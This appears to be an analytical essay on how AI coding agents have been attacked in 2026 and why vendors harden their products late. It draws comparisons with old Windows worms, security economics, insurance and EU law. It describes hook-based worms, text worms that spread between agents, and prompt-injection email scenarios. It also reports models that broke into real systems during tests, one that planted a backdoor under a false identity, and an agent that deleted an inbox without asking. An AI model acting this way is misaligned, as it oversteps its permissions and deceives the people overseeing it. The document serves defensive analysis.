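The attack closest to Blaster so far used the hooks in Claude Code's project settings. On April 29, 2026, attackers published altered versions of four programming packages from SAP, the business software company. Mend's *Shai-Hulud Strikes SAP* (2026) calls this the first supply-chain attack to use a coding assistant's own GitHub access to add malicious code to a company's repository. According to SafeDep's *Config Files That Run Code*, another worm, Miasma, used the settings of seven tools, including Claude Code, Gemini CLI and Cursor, to launch the same malware.

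On August 4 a related worm spread through hundreds of npm packages. If a developer opened an infected project in VS Code or started Claude Code in it, a hook ran the worm. The worm searched the computer for passwords and tokens, then used them to infect more projects and packages. Elastic found that it also labeled its changes with the author name "claude", so they could easily pass for the work of the developer's own agent.

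Counts of the affected packages vary widely. The Hacker News' *Keyv-Linked npm Worm Poisons Hundreds of Packages* (2026) says that one security company had verified 79 package names and another had reported at least 868. It warns that nobody could reproduce the larger totals from a public list. Microsoft counted more than 400 for what appears to be the same worm, according to BTW Media.

Attackers were using Claude Code's settings before npm changed its default, as in the worm that Hive Security linked to the GitHub breach in May. *Shai-Hulud's New Frontier* (Yassin and Rapoport, 2026) is therefore only partly right to present the hooks as a way around that default, which was less than a month old. The August worm also still carried an install script, which would have worked on anyone with an older version of npm. Attackers were using both routes and relied more on the hooks, which the new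 default did not block.

In October, somebody tampered with the official Claude Code extension on Cursor's marketplace (The Hacker News, *Official Claude Code Extension on Cursor Marketplace Trojanized with Persistent SSH Backdoor*, 2026). The altered extension gave the attacker lasting access to users' computers until a new version replaced it. On October 8, a Shai-Hulud worm appeared in the npm package Tensorlake and targeted Claude's configuration files, among other things.

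In November Google described a North Korean group that had broken into the code repositories of cryptocurrency companies. *Backdoor über die Claude-Code-Konfiguration* (Cornelißen, 2026) explains that the group edited the shared Claude Code settings, so that employees who started the agent in those projects downloaded a back door. The group did not need a software flaw, because hooks are a documented feature and Anthropic intends teams to share the file that contains them. The trust prompt probably didn't help much, since most employees would already have accepted their own company's project.

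The table scores each incident against the features of the Windows worms. The scores are judgments, and the column on large customers is the least certain because companies rarely publish their losses.

| Incident | Spread by itself | Victims noticed | Platform plainly at fault | Large customers hit | Easy fix | What changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Melissa, March 1999 | Partly | Yes | No | Yes | No | Microsoft blocked macros from the internet 23 years later |
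| Blaster, August 2003 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Microsoft turned on the firewall within 12 months |
| First Shai-Hulud worm, September 2025 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Partly | Yes | npm turned off install scripts after 10 months |
| Malicious skills on ClawHub, early 2026 | No | Partly | Partly | Unclear | Partly | OpenClaw began scanning every skill within weeks |
| Exposed OpenClaw pages, early 2026 | No | No | Partly | Unclear | Yes | OpenClaw's sandboxing was still partial in the spring |
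| Cline, February 2026 | No | Partly | Yes | Unclear | Yes | Cline removed the sorting agent on the day Khan went public |
| Hooks in Claude Code's settings, spring to autumn 2026 | Yes | Partly | Partly | Yes | Partly | Teams could still share hooks through a project in November |
| Hijacked session, reported September 2026 | Yes | Partly | Unclear | Yes | Unclear | Mandiant advised customers on safer setups |
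| Claude Code extension on Cursor's marketplace, October 2026 | No | Unclear | Unclear | Unclear | Yes | A clean version replaced it |

No attack on an agent has had all five features. The worms in Claude Code's hooks come closest, but like Melissa, they use a feature that works as designed and that many teams rely on. Anthropic could require approval for each new or altered hook, but this would add another prompt for users.

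### What researchers have shown

Researchers have gone further than criminals. Christodorescu and colleagues collected 11 attacks on well-known products, including Microsoft's Copilot, ChatGPT and the coding agents Devin and Cursor, and found that the attacks required no sophisticated tools. TechRadar's *Top AI tools including Claude, Codex, and Hermes installed suspicious code* reports that researchers found 120 websites whose instructions for AI agents mentioned unclaimed names. A criminal could claim one of those names, publish code under it and wait for agents to install it.

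The worms of 2026 were ordinary programs that used an agent to get started, but a worm could also consist only of text. Anthropic and EPFL, a Swiss university, showed that such text can pass between agents through the instruction files the agents keep from one session to the next. A one-paragraph warning to the agents nearly stopped the spread, according to The Hacker News' *AI "Mind Viruses" Can Spread Between Agents Through Persistent Prompt Files* (2026). That is encouraging, though a real attacker would keep looking for wording that gets past the warning.

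Demonstrating an attack gives vendors time to fix the flaw before anyone is harmed, but it rarely forces an unpopular change because no customer has lost anything yet.

### When nobody attacked

In several cases in 2026, models broke into real systems without an attacker directing them. Anthropic disclosed four incidents between July and September and examined them in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026). It had been testing how well its models could hack and had told them they were in a simulation, but a setup mistake had connected them to the internet. One model published a malicious package, which stayed up for about an hour and ran on 15 real systems, according to Trent.

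Anthropic concluded that the models had pursued their tasks recklessly and discounted evidence that their surroundings were real, but it found no attempt to conceal what they did. Meta and Google confirmed that their models had also entered real companies' systems during tests, according to CNN's *An AI model from Meta also hacked another company during testing* (2026) and The Indian Express's *Gemini hacked three companies in first known breakout by Google's AI* (2026).

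The Hacker News' *Claude Mythos 5 Tried to Backdoor a Real Open-Source Project in Testing* (2026) reports a more troubling case from a separate test, in which the model spent 34 hours trying to plant a back door in other people's software and used a false identity when somebody challenged it.

PCs had nothing very similar. The Welchia worm did damage while trying to install patches, but somebody had written it to spread. Agents also cause trouble in ordinary use. In February 2026 Summer Yue, who directs safety and alignment at Meta's superintelligence lab, told OpenClaw to confirm before acting, but it began deleting Yue's inbox without asking. Yue could not stop it from a phone and had to run to the computer.

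Harm from agents that overstep without being attacked may move vendors faster than malware did, because no criminal shares the blame. Anthropic's automatic checker, which the company tested on overstepping agents as well as on attacks, became the default for many users five months after launch, while the Windows XP firewall took almost three years to become the default. Some of that speed surely came from convenience, since the checker spared people from answering prompts and the firewall broke their programs.

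A company can respond to the intrusions during tests by disconnecting its test machines from the internet, which protects outsiders but leaves the product on customers' computers unchanged. It would be much harder to respond that way if an agent broke into another company while doing a customer's routine work.

### Cheaper attacks, fewer alarms

In 2001 an attacker had to know how to write a worm and usually earned nothing from it, but neither is true now. Krebs on Security describes an apparently unskilled attacker who used commercial AI services to break into more than 600 firewall devices in at least 55 countries within five weeks. When a target was well defended, the attacker moved on.

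AI also shortens the time between a patch and an attack. Defenders were already patching too slowly to stop the Sasser worm in 2004. Cornelißen reports that Google found a system on an attacker's server that compares a web program's code before and after a patch, identifies the flaw, writes an exploit and uses it without human involvement. Google called it the first such case it had seen. In another case, agents collected thousands of passwords and other credentials in under six hours, according to SiliconANGLE's *Google says attackers used AI agents to steal credentials* (2026).

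Stolen access to AI models is now valuable enough for criminals to resell. The victim pays the bill, which exceeded $100,000 a day in some of Google's cases. One group that steals such access has also released its malware for anyone to use, and Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Coding Tools Now a Prime Target for Threat Actors, Google Warns* reports that Google expects imitators. Imitators would have many targets. LeadDev's *Shai-Hulud shows engineering teams have a new AI security problem* (2026) describes a survey in which 81 percent of teams gave coding agents write access, and nearly a quarter let the agents use people's own credentials.

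On November 24, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre reported "a marked rise" since September in attacks by people using AI agents, according to CyberScoop's *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks* (2026). The attackers combined automated tools with cheap open models or illegally resold access. The agency found the attacks faster, cheaper and more persistent, but not new, and thought good security practice would have prevented nearly all of them. According to Google Cloud, Mandiant attributed the vast majority of successful break-ins in 2025 to human and organizational failures, and did not regard 2025 as the year in which AI directly caused breaches.

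These reports mostly concern attackers who use AI, and they may never touch a victim's agent. An increase in attacks also doesn't necessarily put more pressure on vendors. Thieves who want to sell passwords benefit from going unnoticed, so victims may discover much of the increase late or never. Reselling a victim's access to a model is an exception, because the victim is eventually billed for the usage.

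### Updates and remote shutdown

Agent vendors can respond much faster than Microsoft could in 2003, when it had to wait for millions of owners to install a patch. Most agents depend on a model that runs on the vendor's servers, where the vendor can add a filter for everyone at once or cut off a hijacked account. Code hosts can act quickly too. During the Miasma outbreak, Microsoft had 73 infected repositories disabled within 105 seconds, according to the blog Pocket Democracy (2026). Even if that figure is right, Slammer infections could have doubled 12 times in that period, but the new worms have to wait for a developer to open a project or install a package, which gives defenders more time.

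Attackers have started to punish victims who respond quickly. *Shai-Hulud Worm Steals AI Credentials via Tensorlake npm* (Cross, 2026) reports that the worm in Tensorlake deletes the user's entire home folder if somebody cancels the stolen GitHub tokens. Victims should normally cancel stolen tokens first, but here they have to remove the worm before doing so.

Companies can also control only some agents remotely. OpenClaw runs on its owners' machines, often with whichever model they choose, so no single company can switch it off. Automatic updates can also deliver attacks as well as repairs. If the attacker had published through Cline's extension instead of its command-line program, automatic updates could have delivered the attack to millions of users.

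If a vendor can end an outbreak in an hour, fewer customers suffer, and the unsafe default that allowed the outbreak is more likely to remain. The Blaster worm stayed on people's computers for months, so Microsoft could not easily treat it as a passing problem.

### Four incidents that could do it

**A destructive worm in project settings.** If the August worm had deleted files wherever it went, as the Tensorlake version could, the destruction would have spread by itself, visibly, through companies of every size. Vendors would then most likely make agents ignore a project's hooks and skills until somebody approved that exact version. npm has already made a similar change, so vendors know roughly what would break. They could also argue that people would read prompts about changed commands because those prompts are rare.

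**A poisoned update to a popular agent.** The poisoned Cline release was downloaded about 4,000 times, and its payload was fairly harmless. A similar attack that put a credential stealer in an agent with millions of users would probably force vendors to require human approval for every release and delay automatic updates. GitHub already offers the approval step for npm packages, and since July 2026 its update service, Dependabot, has waited three days before proposing most new releases. The vendor would clearly be at fault, and customers would hardly notice the fix. But updates would still run with full user trust once installed.

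**An agent could cause serious damage while doing ordinary work.** It might erase a large customer's records or break into a supplier's systems to finish a routine task. This kind of incident is the most likely to make an enforced sandbox the default, because the vendor could not blame a criminal or a careless click. Several products already include the sandbox, as Windows XP included the firewall. But a vendor could still blame the customer for giving the agent too much access, so one such accident might not be enough.

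**An email that steals from many mailboxes.** A single message could persuade thousands of agents to forward private documents. The natural protection is egress control, such as blocking mail to new recipients unless the user approves, together with separate credentials for agents. This change would probably come slowest, because the victims might not find out for months, the vendor could blame whoever wrote the email, and the fix would interfere with work that people want agents to do. It would come sooner if the message also told each agent to send a copy to everyone in the address book, because the copies would overload mail servers, as Melissa's did.

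## Why platform companies add security late

The victims of such an email would lose private documents, while the company that made the agent might lose nothing. The Cambridge computer scientist Ross Anderson argued in *Why Information Security is Hard* (2001) that weak incentives like this cause at least as much insecurity as technical mistakes do. He gave the example of disputed cash machine withdrawals. American banks had to prove the customer wrong, but in Britain, Norway and the Netherlands the customer had to prove the bank wrong. This was almost impossible, so banks in those countries grew careless and eventually suffered epidemics of fraud. American banks had much less fraud despite spending less on security, because they spent the money more effectively.

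### "Ship it on Tuesday"

Anderson used the same kind of reasoning to explain why Windows 95 had so little protection:

1. An operating system becomes more valuable to each user as more people use it, partly because popular systems attract more software. Economists call this a network effect.
2. The first copy costs a fortune to write and further copies cost almost nothing. Customers who have bought programs and learned to use them also find it expensive to switch. Markets like this tend to end up with one dominant company, so an early lead is worth a great deal.
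3. To get that lead, the company has to attract outside developers, perhaps even more than users, because users go where the programs are.
4. Security makes developers' work harder. It is easier to write a program that can change any file than one that has to ask.
5. The company therefore does best to release its product early, let programs do almost anything, and make repairs later.

Anderson summed up this approach as "we'll ship it on Tuesday and get it right by version 3". He thought it was rational for any company in such a race, though cynics blamed Bill Gates's character. The company also has a reason to leave the remaining security work to users, as a permission prompt does, because users matter less to it than developers do.

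Anderson and Tyler Moore later extended this argument, saying that once a company dominates its market, it "may add more security than is needed", but in a form that makes it harder for customers to leave (quoted in TaoSecurity's *Excerpts from Ross Anderson / Tyler Moore Paper*).

Anderson gives an example in the textbook chapter *Economics* (2020). A company with 100 employees has paid $150 each for Microsoft Office, or $15,000. It will switch to a free rival if retraining people and converting files costs less than that. In 2003 Microsoft introduced a system that let people control who could read or print their documents, even on somebody else's computer. A company with thousands of protected files from its customers would have needed the customers' permission to convert them. Leaving Office would have cost far more than $15,000, and Microsoft could have raised its price accordingly.

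The system protected confidential documents, but it failed at the time because American companies recognized the trap, European governments objected, and Microsoft couldn't get it to work properly with Vista.

### Two hundred used cars

Customers could pay more for secure products if they could tell which ones were secure. Anderson borrowed an example from the economist George Akerlof to show what happens when they can't. A town has 200 used cars for sale. Half are good cars worth $3,000 each, and half are "lemons" worth $1,000 each. The sellers know which are which, but the buyers don't.

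A buyer with an even chance of getting a good car worth $3,000 or a lemon worth $1,000 would offer the average, $2,000. But nobody with a $3,000 car will sell it for $2,000, so only the lemons stay on the market. Buyers notice, and the price falls to $1,000. No good cars are sold, even though some people would have paid $3,000 for one they could trust.

Software buyers have the same trouble. If they can't tell a good antivirus program at $20 from a poor one at $10, they might as well buy the cheap one, and the better company can't recover what it spent on quality. Anderson and Moore point out that the problem can be even worse with software than with used cars, because the seller may not know how secure the software is either.

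Even a well-informed buyer has little reason to pay for other people's safety. The economist Hal Varian observed that someone might spend $100 on antivirus software to protect their own PC, but not even $1 to stop attackers from using that PC against Amazon. Economists call harm to outsiders, such as air pollution, a negative externality. If a developer's coding agent starts a worm, much of the damage falls on strangers who use the same packages.

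### The vendor's sum

The argument comes down to an inequality. A vendor should harden its product when:

lost customers + liability + support costs > lost developers + lost features + delay

The left side is the vendor's expected loss if it doesn't harden its platform, and the right side is the cost of hardening. The figures below are invented. They are in millions of dollars over a year and assume that hardening would prevent all the losses on the left.

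| | During the race | After winning it |
|---|---|---|
| Lost customers | 20 | 20 |
| Liability | 4 | 10 |
| Support costs | 6 | 30 |
| **Cost of not hardening** | **30** | **60** |
| Lost developers | 25 | 5 |
| Lost features | 15 | 15 |
| Delay | 20 | 5 |
| **Cost of hardening** | **60** | **25** |

The $20 million for lost customers in the first column could be a one-in-ten chance of an attack that drives away $200 million of business. While the vendor is still competing for the market, hardening costs twice as much as it saves, so the vendor waits. After the vendor has won, hardening saves more than it costs, because developers have no better platform to move to, a few months' delay matters less, and many more users call for help when something breaks.

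Suppose the same attacks also cost users and third parties $50 million that the vendor never has to repay. Total losses during the race would then be $80 million, more than the $60 million cost of hardening, but the vendor would still wait because it would bear only $30 million of those losses.

### Microsoft won years before it hardened Windows

Microsoft's early products fit the theory well. DOS and Windows 95 let programs do almost anything, and huge numbers of developers wrote for them. Windows NT had proper access checks, but most of its programs ran with administrator rights or needed something equally dangerous, so Anderson thought the checks were often irrelevant.

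The timing of the security fixes fits this explanation less well. Microsoft had won the PC market by the mid-1990s but didn't turn on the Windows firewall by default until 2004. Its dominance had reduced the commercial cost of adding security for years, but Microsoft still put it off.

The reason is probably that lock-in also protects an insecure vendor. A family whose PC caught Blaster had no convenient alternative to Windows, so Microsoft risked losing few home customers. But a company running Microsoft's IIS web server could switch to Apache, which was free and already more popular. Some customers considered leaving after Code Red and Nimda, which put pressure on Microsoft shortly before the Gates memo.

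Dominance did help Microsoft once it had decided to improve security. Windows XP Service Pack 2 broke some programs, and Vista's prompts annoyed people until developers rewrote their software. A smaller company might have lost those developers to a rival, but few developers could do without Windows.

Microsoft's record only partly supports Anderson and Moore's argument about lock-in. In 2001 Microsoft was promoting Passport, which let people log in to many websites with one password. This was convenient for users, but it also made Microsoft an intermediary in their online shopping and pushed the participating sites toward Microsoft's server software. Anderson also cites Peter Gutmann's complaint that Microsoft put much more effort into protecting premium video than into protecting users' credit card numbers. But Microsoft's most useful protections, which were the firewall, automatic updates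 and the change to Autorun, didn't lock anybody in.

### Why the iPhone didn't wait

Apple put every app in a sandbox when it opened the App Store in July 2008, even though it needed developers and was hoping for only about one percent of that year's mobile phone market. By Anderson's reasoning, a company in that position should have left apps unrestricted. Android reached its first phones a few months later, with even fewer users, and also kept each app's files separate. Google barely reviewed Android apps, so Apple's fondness for control can't be the whole explanation for early sandboxing.

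The theory has to take account of existing software, which made hardening expensive for Windows but not for a new phone.

Developers may accept security restrictions if a platform offers them enough in return. Several million people had bought iPhones for the built-in programs before outside apps existed. Apple then gave developers a store on every one of those phones and 70 percent of each sale, which was enough to make up for the sandbox. The sandbox may even have helped sales, because people are more willing to try a stranger's app for a dollar if it can't damage the phone or read their other apps' data.

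Apple also added lock-in before it was dominant. A company that profits from control, as Apple did through its store, has a reason to build it in from the start, and on the iPhone some of that control protected users.

The right side of the vendor's inequality was small for Apple from the beginning. The question is whether agents are more like the iPhone or Windows in this respect.

### Developers count twice

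Agents fall somewhere in between, because the platforms are new but many of the tools they run are old. Anthropic calls sandboxing "safe but high-maintenance" because somebody has to configure each new capability.

Developers also have more influence over agents than they had over Windows. They write the skills and connectors that make an agent useful, as they once wrote programs for Windows, but they are also among the most important customers for coding agents. If a restriction annoys them, the vendor can lose both extensions and subscriptions.

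Many users want fewer limits. In June 2026, 49.5 percent of active users of Claude Code's terminal version had written a rule that let some shell commands run without a permission prompt, according to Anthropic. Many of the rules were as broad as the Python rule that some OpenAI employees used. In a Cursor forum thread titled *Deep dive on sandbox*, a developer called the sandbox "a useless obstacle" to running tests and cloud tools and asked the company to remove it.

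The vendors face the same pressure. Anthropic writes that a year earlier it would have refused to give Claude enough access to take down one of the company's internal services. That access is now routine because the agents have become too useful to restrict. Anthropic acknowledges that better models and safeguards make a failure less likely, but that the damage one could do keeps growing.

### A sandbox that sells

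Unlike the Windows XP firewall, a sandbox around an agent makes everyday use more pleasant, because the agent can work inside it without stopping for approval. Coding tools now advertise this. Cursor's *Agent Sandboxing* describes the feature as a way to interrupt users less while keeping the existing level of security, and Cursor has reported that sandboxed agents stop 40 percent less often than others. By early 2026, about a third of Cursor's requests ran in a sandbox. Zed, another code editor, sandboxes its agent's terminal by default and blocks it from using the network or changing files outside the project.

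The "lost features" term in the inequality can then become a gain. PC vendors rarely had that advantage, which is the best reason to expect agents to get sandboxes sooner than PCs did.

However, it helps only with protections that replace prompts. If agents can already read the whole disk without asking, restricting what they read won't remove any prompts, and it may break some tools. This may partly be why Codex limits writing by default but leaves most files readable.

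A vendor can also remove permission prompts without building a sandbox. Claude Code's auto mode does this by having a second model check the agent's actions. Anthropic reports that users at business customers that adopted auto mode complete about 25 percent more pull requests, which are proposed changes to a project's code. The most enthusiastic users may have been the first to switch it on, but the figure still helps sell the product. Anthropic has also stopped charging Claude Code subscribers for the extra text the second model processes, so turning the check off no longer saves them money. If a checker is as convenient as a sandbox and breaks fewer tools, vendors and customers may settle for the checker.

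### On whose computer?

In October 2025 Anthropic announced two forms of isolation for Claude Code. On a user's own computer, Claude Code got a sandbox that the user could turn on. In the new web version, every session ran in a cloud sandbox, and the user's GitHub credentials stayed outside it. When the agent tried to send code to GitHub, a proxy checked the request, for example to confirm that the code was going to the permitted branch, before adding the real credentials.

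Anthropic was selling the same agent for use on laptops and in the cloud, but the risk fell on different people. An agent that goes wrong on a laptop mostly harms the laptop's owner. An agent that escapes its sandbox in the cloud could reach the vendor's systems or other customers, and the vendor would have to clean up. Anthropic built stronger protection in the cloud, as Anderson's theory predicts.

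The difference is also partly because isolation is easier to add in the cloud, where a session starts on a clean machine without the user's older tools and settings. Either way, isolation will spread as more work moves to the cloud. Cursor also offers cloud agents, which it says can now control their own computers.

### Competing on security

Companies that use agents can switch vendors more easily than Microsoft's locked-in customers could. MCP and the skill format are open standards, so many connectors and skills work with several vendors' products. A vendor that has a serious security incident could therefore lose customers faster than Microsoft did. But a vendor that adds restrictions could also lose customers to a rival with fewer, and no agent vendor has a market lead as safe as the one that let Microsoft risk annoying developers.

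Competition rewards security only if buyers can compare how secure products are, and vendors have started trying to help them do so. Anthropic paid Trajectory Labs to attack Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex with 72 hidden-instruction scenarios, running each scenario ten times per model. None of the 720 attempts on each of three Claude models in auto mode succeeded, while 42 of the 720 attempts (5.83 percent) on GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex's comparable mode did.

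Trajectory Labs withheld the scenarios from Anthropic, which makes the result more credible. But the test left out the browser protections that Anthropic and OpenAI build into their own products, and OpenAI had released a new version of its checker by the time Anthropic published. Anthropic also commissioned the test and published the result. Anderson had seen the risk of such an arrangement in the Common Criteria, a government-backed scheme for certifying secure products, where vendors paid for their own evaluations and so looked for the most lenient evaluator.

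Companies can also escape the market for lemons by being open about their security. Anthropic released the code of its sandbox so that outsiders could inspect the boundary, according to ZenML's *Containment Architectures for AI Agents Across Product Lines*. It has also published accounts of how its containment failed, which InfoQ's *Anthropic Details How It Contains Claude Across Web, Code, and Cowork* (2026) calls the most notable part of the company's report. A used-car dealer who lets a mechanic inspect a car can ask more than $1,000 for it, but few buyers of agents have an expert who can inspect an agent's security.

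The inequality is least useful for explaining OpenClaw, because the software is free and a theft costs the project little revenue. The project's quick response to the malicious skills on ClawHub suggests that reputation still matters to its maintainers.

### The IT department's say

Large companies can afford to review a product's security before they adopt it. When Anthropic made auto mode the default for individuals and teams in August 2026, it left the feature optional for enterprise customers so that their administrators could review it first. Such reviews can delay a safer default as easily as a riskier one. In this case, the delay kept the old prompts in place for longer, although auto mode had stopped far more dangerous commands in Anthropic's tests.

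Administrators can also speed up adoption. Garner Health used a central setting to turn on auto mode for all 550 of its employees, without having to persuade each of them. If a few large customers insisted on a sandbox, a vendor would have to make one that works with those customers' tools, and could then offer it to everyone.

It isn't clear that they will insist. Hinton (2026), in *Security Leaders Say AI Innovation Comes First. Insurers Are Asking Questions*, reports on a poll by the security consultancy Tevora. Two in five security leaders said their company puts AI innovation ahead of security, and only 16 percent said security comes first. Tevora sells security advice and benefits from such findings, but the findings match its report that security chiefs often get involved after the business has bought the AI tools.

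Banks have been firmer. *When An AI Agent Calls Your Insurer, Who Sent It?* (Hinton, 2026) reports that at least five large American banks block outside AI agents from customers' accounts, and that the brokerage Charles Schwab stops Meta's Muse agent from moving money. A bank that may have to refund a theft has a strong reason to prevent it, as American banks did with cash machines. It may also prefer customers to use its own app. If banks later admit only agents from approved vendors, the approval could both protect accounts and shut out small competitors, which is the kind of security Anderson and Moore warned about.

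### Insurers and "silent AI"

Insurance could in principle correct the vendor's incentives. An insurer that covers losses from attacks could charge careless companies more, and those companies would then demand safer agents. But if the insurer can't tell which companies are careless, it has to charge everyone a similar price. Careful companies then drop their coverage because they are paying for the careless ones, much as owners of good used cars stay out of a market where buyers can't tell good cars from bad.

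The insurer also needs losses that don't all happen at once. House fires in different cities are largely independent, but a worm can hit thousands of customers in a day. Anderson and Moore thought this made worms unattractive to insure, and doubted that Microsoft could have bought insurance if the law had made it pay for flaws in its software. Many companies' agents depend on the same few models, so one successful attack could similarly produce many claims at once.

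Until recently, ordinary business insurance policies covered AI by default because they didn't mention it, which lawyers call "silent AI". *Arising Out of AI?* (Lyons, 2026) compares the end of silent AI to the end of "silent cyber" about twenty years ago, when insurers excluded hacking from general policies and began selling separate cover for it. In January 2026 the Insurance Services Office, which drafts standard American policies, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI. The broadest removes cover for injuries, property damage and harms such as libel that arise from generative AI. More insurers have been asking state regulators for permission to use these exclusions, according to a lawyer interviewed in *Insurer Interest in AI Coverage Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent* (Jergler, 2026).

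Those exclusions apply to general liability policies, but claims for stolen data fall mainly under cyber insurance, which has changed less. Claims Journal's *As AI Agents Go Rogue, Cyber Insurers Are Adapting Their Policies* (2026) found that insurers were mostly clarifying how their existing wording applied to AI. Coverage is less clear when there is no attacker. If a company gives an agent access to its network to repair security flaws, and the agent exploits one and exposes customers' data, a policy that covers unauthorized access may not pay, because nobody broke in. Some in the industry are discussing an exclusion for cases where a single model's failure harms many companies at once.

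An insurance exclusion leaves the loss with the company that uses the agent. That company might then demand better protection from the vendor, or it might keep using the agent as before. Conditions on coverage would put more direct pressure on vendors. Insurers have begun asking customers about their rules for using AI, their lists of AI systems and how they assess the risks, but these questions are about paperwork. To change the defaults, an insurer would have to ask whether the agents run in a sandbox and charge more if they don't.

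A San Francisco startup called Harbor plans to go further by monitoring every agent a company runs, blocking dangerous actions, and insuring the remaining risk with its own money, according to Insurance Business' *AI exclusions are spreading* (2026). Like the American banks in Anderson's example, Harbor would be able to prevent a loss and would have to pay for it if it happened. It has raised $10 million, compared with a global cyber insurance market worth nearly $15 billion in 2025.

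## What law and liability can force

Harbor would insure the agents it monitors, taking on a liability that software companies have nearly always refused. The Windows XP license, for example, capped what Microsoft could owe a customer at the price of the software or five dollars, whichever was greater. Windows XP users who lost files to the Blaster worm had accepted those terms when they set up their computers.

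American courts generally enforced such licenses. The construction company M.A. Mortenson prepared a bid with a program from Timberline Software, and an error in the program made the bid about $1.95 million too low. Timberline already knew about the error, but in 2000 the Washington Supreme Court held Mortenson to the license, which limited its claim to the price of the program. A family whose PC caught a worm had an even weaker case, since a criminal had written the worm and Microsoft had usually published a patch.

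### What the law did while the worms spread

The US government did act against Microsoft over security in those years, but the case concerned the company's login service, Passport. Consumer groups complained about Passport to the Federal Trade Commission in July 2001, the month the Code Red worm spread. Microsoft settled in August 2002.

The FTC had accused Microsoft of making false promises. Microsoft told customers that paying through Passport was safer than paying the same website directly, though most of them got the same security either way. It also kept a sign-in history that its privacy policy didn't mention. The FTC found no break-in and imposed no fine, according to InternetNews' *Microsoft Cuts Passport Deal With FTC*. But Microsoft had to run a security program for Passport and pass an independent audit every two years for 20 years.

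The order required no changes to Windows, and XP's firewall stayed off by default for another two years. Gates sent his security memo almost seven months before the settlement, so the settlement can't have prompted it, though the investigation may have added to the pressure. Cases about false promises also have limited force, because a company can avoid the next one by promising less.

California took a different approach after someone broke into a state computer in April 2002 and reached the payroll records of about 265,000 public employees, who weren't told until weeks later. From July 2003, state law required organizations to tell Californians when an outsider had obtained sensitive data about them. The duty fell on whoever held the data, so a bank that lost records through a flaw in Windows had to notify its customers, but Microsoft did not.

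The California law probably did more for security than the Passport order. It applied only to unencrypted data, which gave companies a reason to encrypt, and other states copied it. *Do Data Breach Disclosure Laws Reduce Identity Theft?* (Romanosky, Telang and Acquisti, 2011) estimated that such laws cut identity theft from data breaches by about 6 percent, a modest effect, none of which came from safer defaults in Windows.

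### Seven and a half years for a password

Lawmakers eventually set a technical default for cameras and routers rather than PCs. In 2016 the Mirai malware spread among connected devices by trying a short list of factory-set usernames and passwords. It took control of 300,000 devices, and criminals used them to disrupt websites including those of the BBC and Netflix, according to the law firm Arnold & Porter (2024).

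The British government published a voluntary code of practice in 2018, and Parliament passed a binding law in December 2022. The law took effect on April 29, 2024, about seven and a half years after Mirai. It bans easily guessed default passwords such as "admin" or "12345" (Irish Legal News, *UK laws to protect consumers from cyber-attacks come into force*), but a manufacturer can still give each device its own password. Fines can reach £10 million or 4 percent of worldwide revenue (The Hacker News, 2024). California acted sooner, passing a ban on default passwords in 2018 that applied from 2020 (Schneier, *The UK Bans Default Passwords*). Even that ban took effect more than three years after Mirai, whereas Microsoft turned on the Windows firewall within a year of Blaster without any law requiring it.

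The password ban is easy to enforce because an inspector can open two boxes and compare the passwords. A similar rule for agents could use the first test of a hardened platform, in which a newly installed agent tries to read a file outside its folder. But a legislature that banned such access by default would face objections, because many people want an agent to read files all over their computer, whereas nobody wanted cameras to share a password.

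### Which agents fall under the Cyber Resilience Act

The British ban applies to connected devices, so it doesn't cover an agent downloaded onto a laptop. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2024/2847* (2024), usually called the Cyber Resilience Act, covers such an agent because it sets security requirements for almost all hardware and software sold in the EU that connects to a device or network.

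In July 2026, the European Commission published non-binding guidance on how it interprets the Act. According to Orrick's *EU Cyber Resilience Act* (2026), software counts as a product if the user downloads or installs it and runs it on their own systems. Software that runs only on the provider's servers usually doesn't count, except for remote processing that the manufacturer designed and that the installed product needs in order to work.

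Nobody has yet tested these definitions on agents in court, but they suggest the following:

| Product | Covered? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, Codex or Cursor on a user's computer | Yes | The user installs it |
| The vendor's own model, when such an agent depends on it | Probably | The agent can't work without it |
| Another company's model that the agent calls | Probably not as part of the agent | The agent's maker didn't design it |
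| An agent that people use only through a website | Usually not | It runs on the provider's servers |
| OpenClaw | Not if nobody makes money from it | The Act covers open-source software only in commercial use |
| A free skill from a stranger | Probably not | It is free, and may contain no code |

Cloud services have separate EU rules, which mainly concern the provider's own networks. Open-source software is less clear-cut than the table shows. Under the guidance, free software can count as commercial if it helps its maker sell something else. This may apply to Codex's command-line program, because OpenAI publishes the code but sells the subscriptions people use with it.

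Skills are the largest gap in the Act, which defines software as computer code, because a skill may consist entirely of English sentences. Merely hosting software in an open repository doesn't count as selling it, so a site such as skills.sh could also escape the manufacturer's duties. A manufacturer has to check the outside components it builds into its product, but it was the user who installed Karli's credential-stealing skills.

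### What "secure by default" requires

The Act says that covered products must have "a secure by default configuration", unless a business customer has agreed otherwise for a custom-made product. It doesn't mention sandboxes or agents. The manufacturer has to assess the risks and decide which protections they call for. Its requirements overlap with the four tests for a hardened platform, but only partly:

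| Test | Closest requirement in the Act | What remains open |
|---|---|---|
| Isolation on by default | Secure default settings, few points of attack, limits on the damage from an incident | Whether these require a sandbox |
| Verified extensions that can't change unnoticed | Protection of programs and settings against changes the user hasn't authorized | Who published the extension |
| Risky functions off | Secure default settings | Which functions count as risky |
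| Most users on a patched version | Automatic security updates by default, where applicable, and free of charge | How many users opt out |

Orrick reports that the guidance doesn't let a manufacturer set its standard for acceptable risk according to its own risk tolerance, commercial strategy or costs. If no available protection is good enough, the manufacturer may have to change what the product does. On that reading, a manufacturer would struggle to defend an agent that can read the whole disk by default if it already had a working sandbox but left it turned off.

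The Act also bans the sale of products with "known exploitable vulnerabilities", and every vendor knows that prompt injection sometimes works on its agents. If regulators counted prompt injection as such a vulnerability, they would have to ban nearly every agent on the market, so they will probably treat it as a remaining risk that the vendor has to contain. That would favor sandboxes and egress control over a better-trained model, because a vendor can show an inspector what these controls block.

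But for most products, the manufacturer will declare compliance on its own responsibility, without an outside inspection beforehand, and authorities may check later. The Act reserves stricter checks for a list of important products. The list includes browsers, operating systems, password managers, virtual machine software and container systems, but not coding agents or office agents. The software that confines an agent may therefore get a tougher examination than the agent itself.

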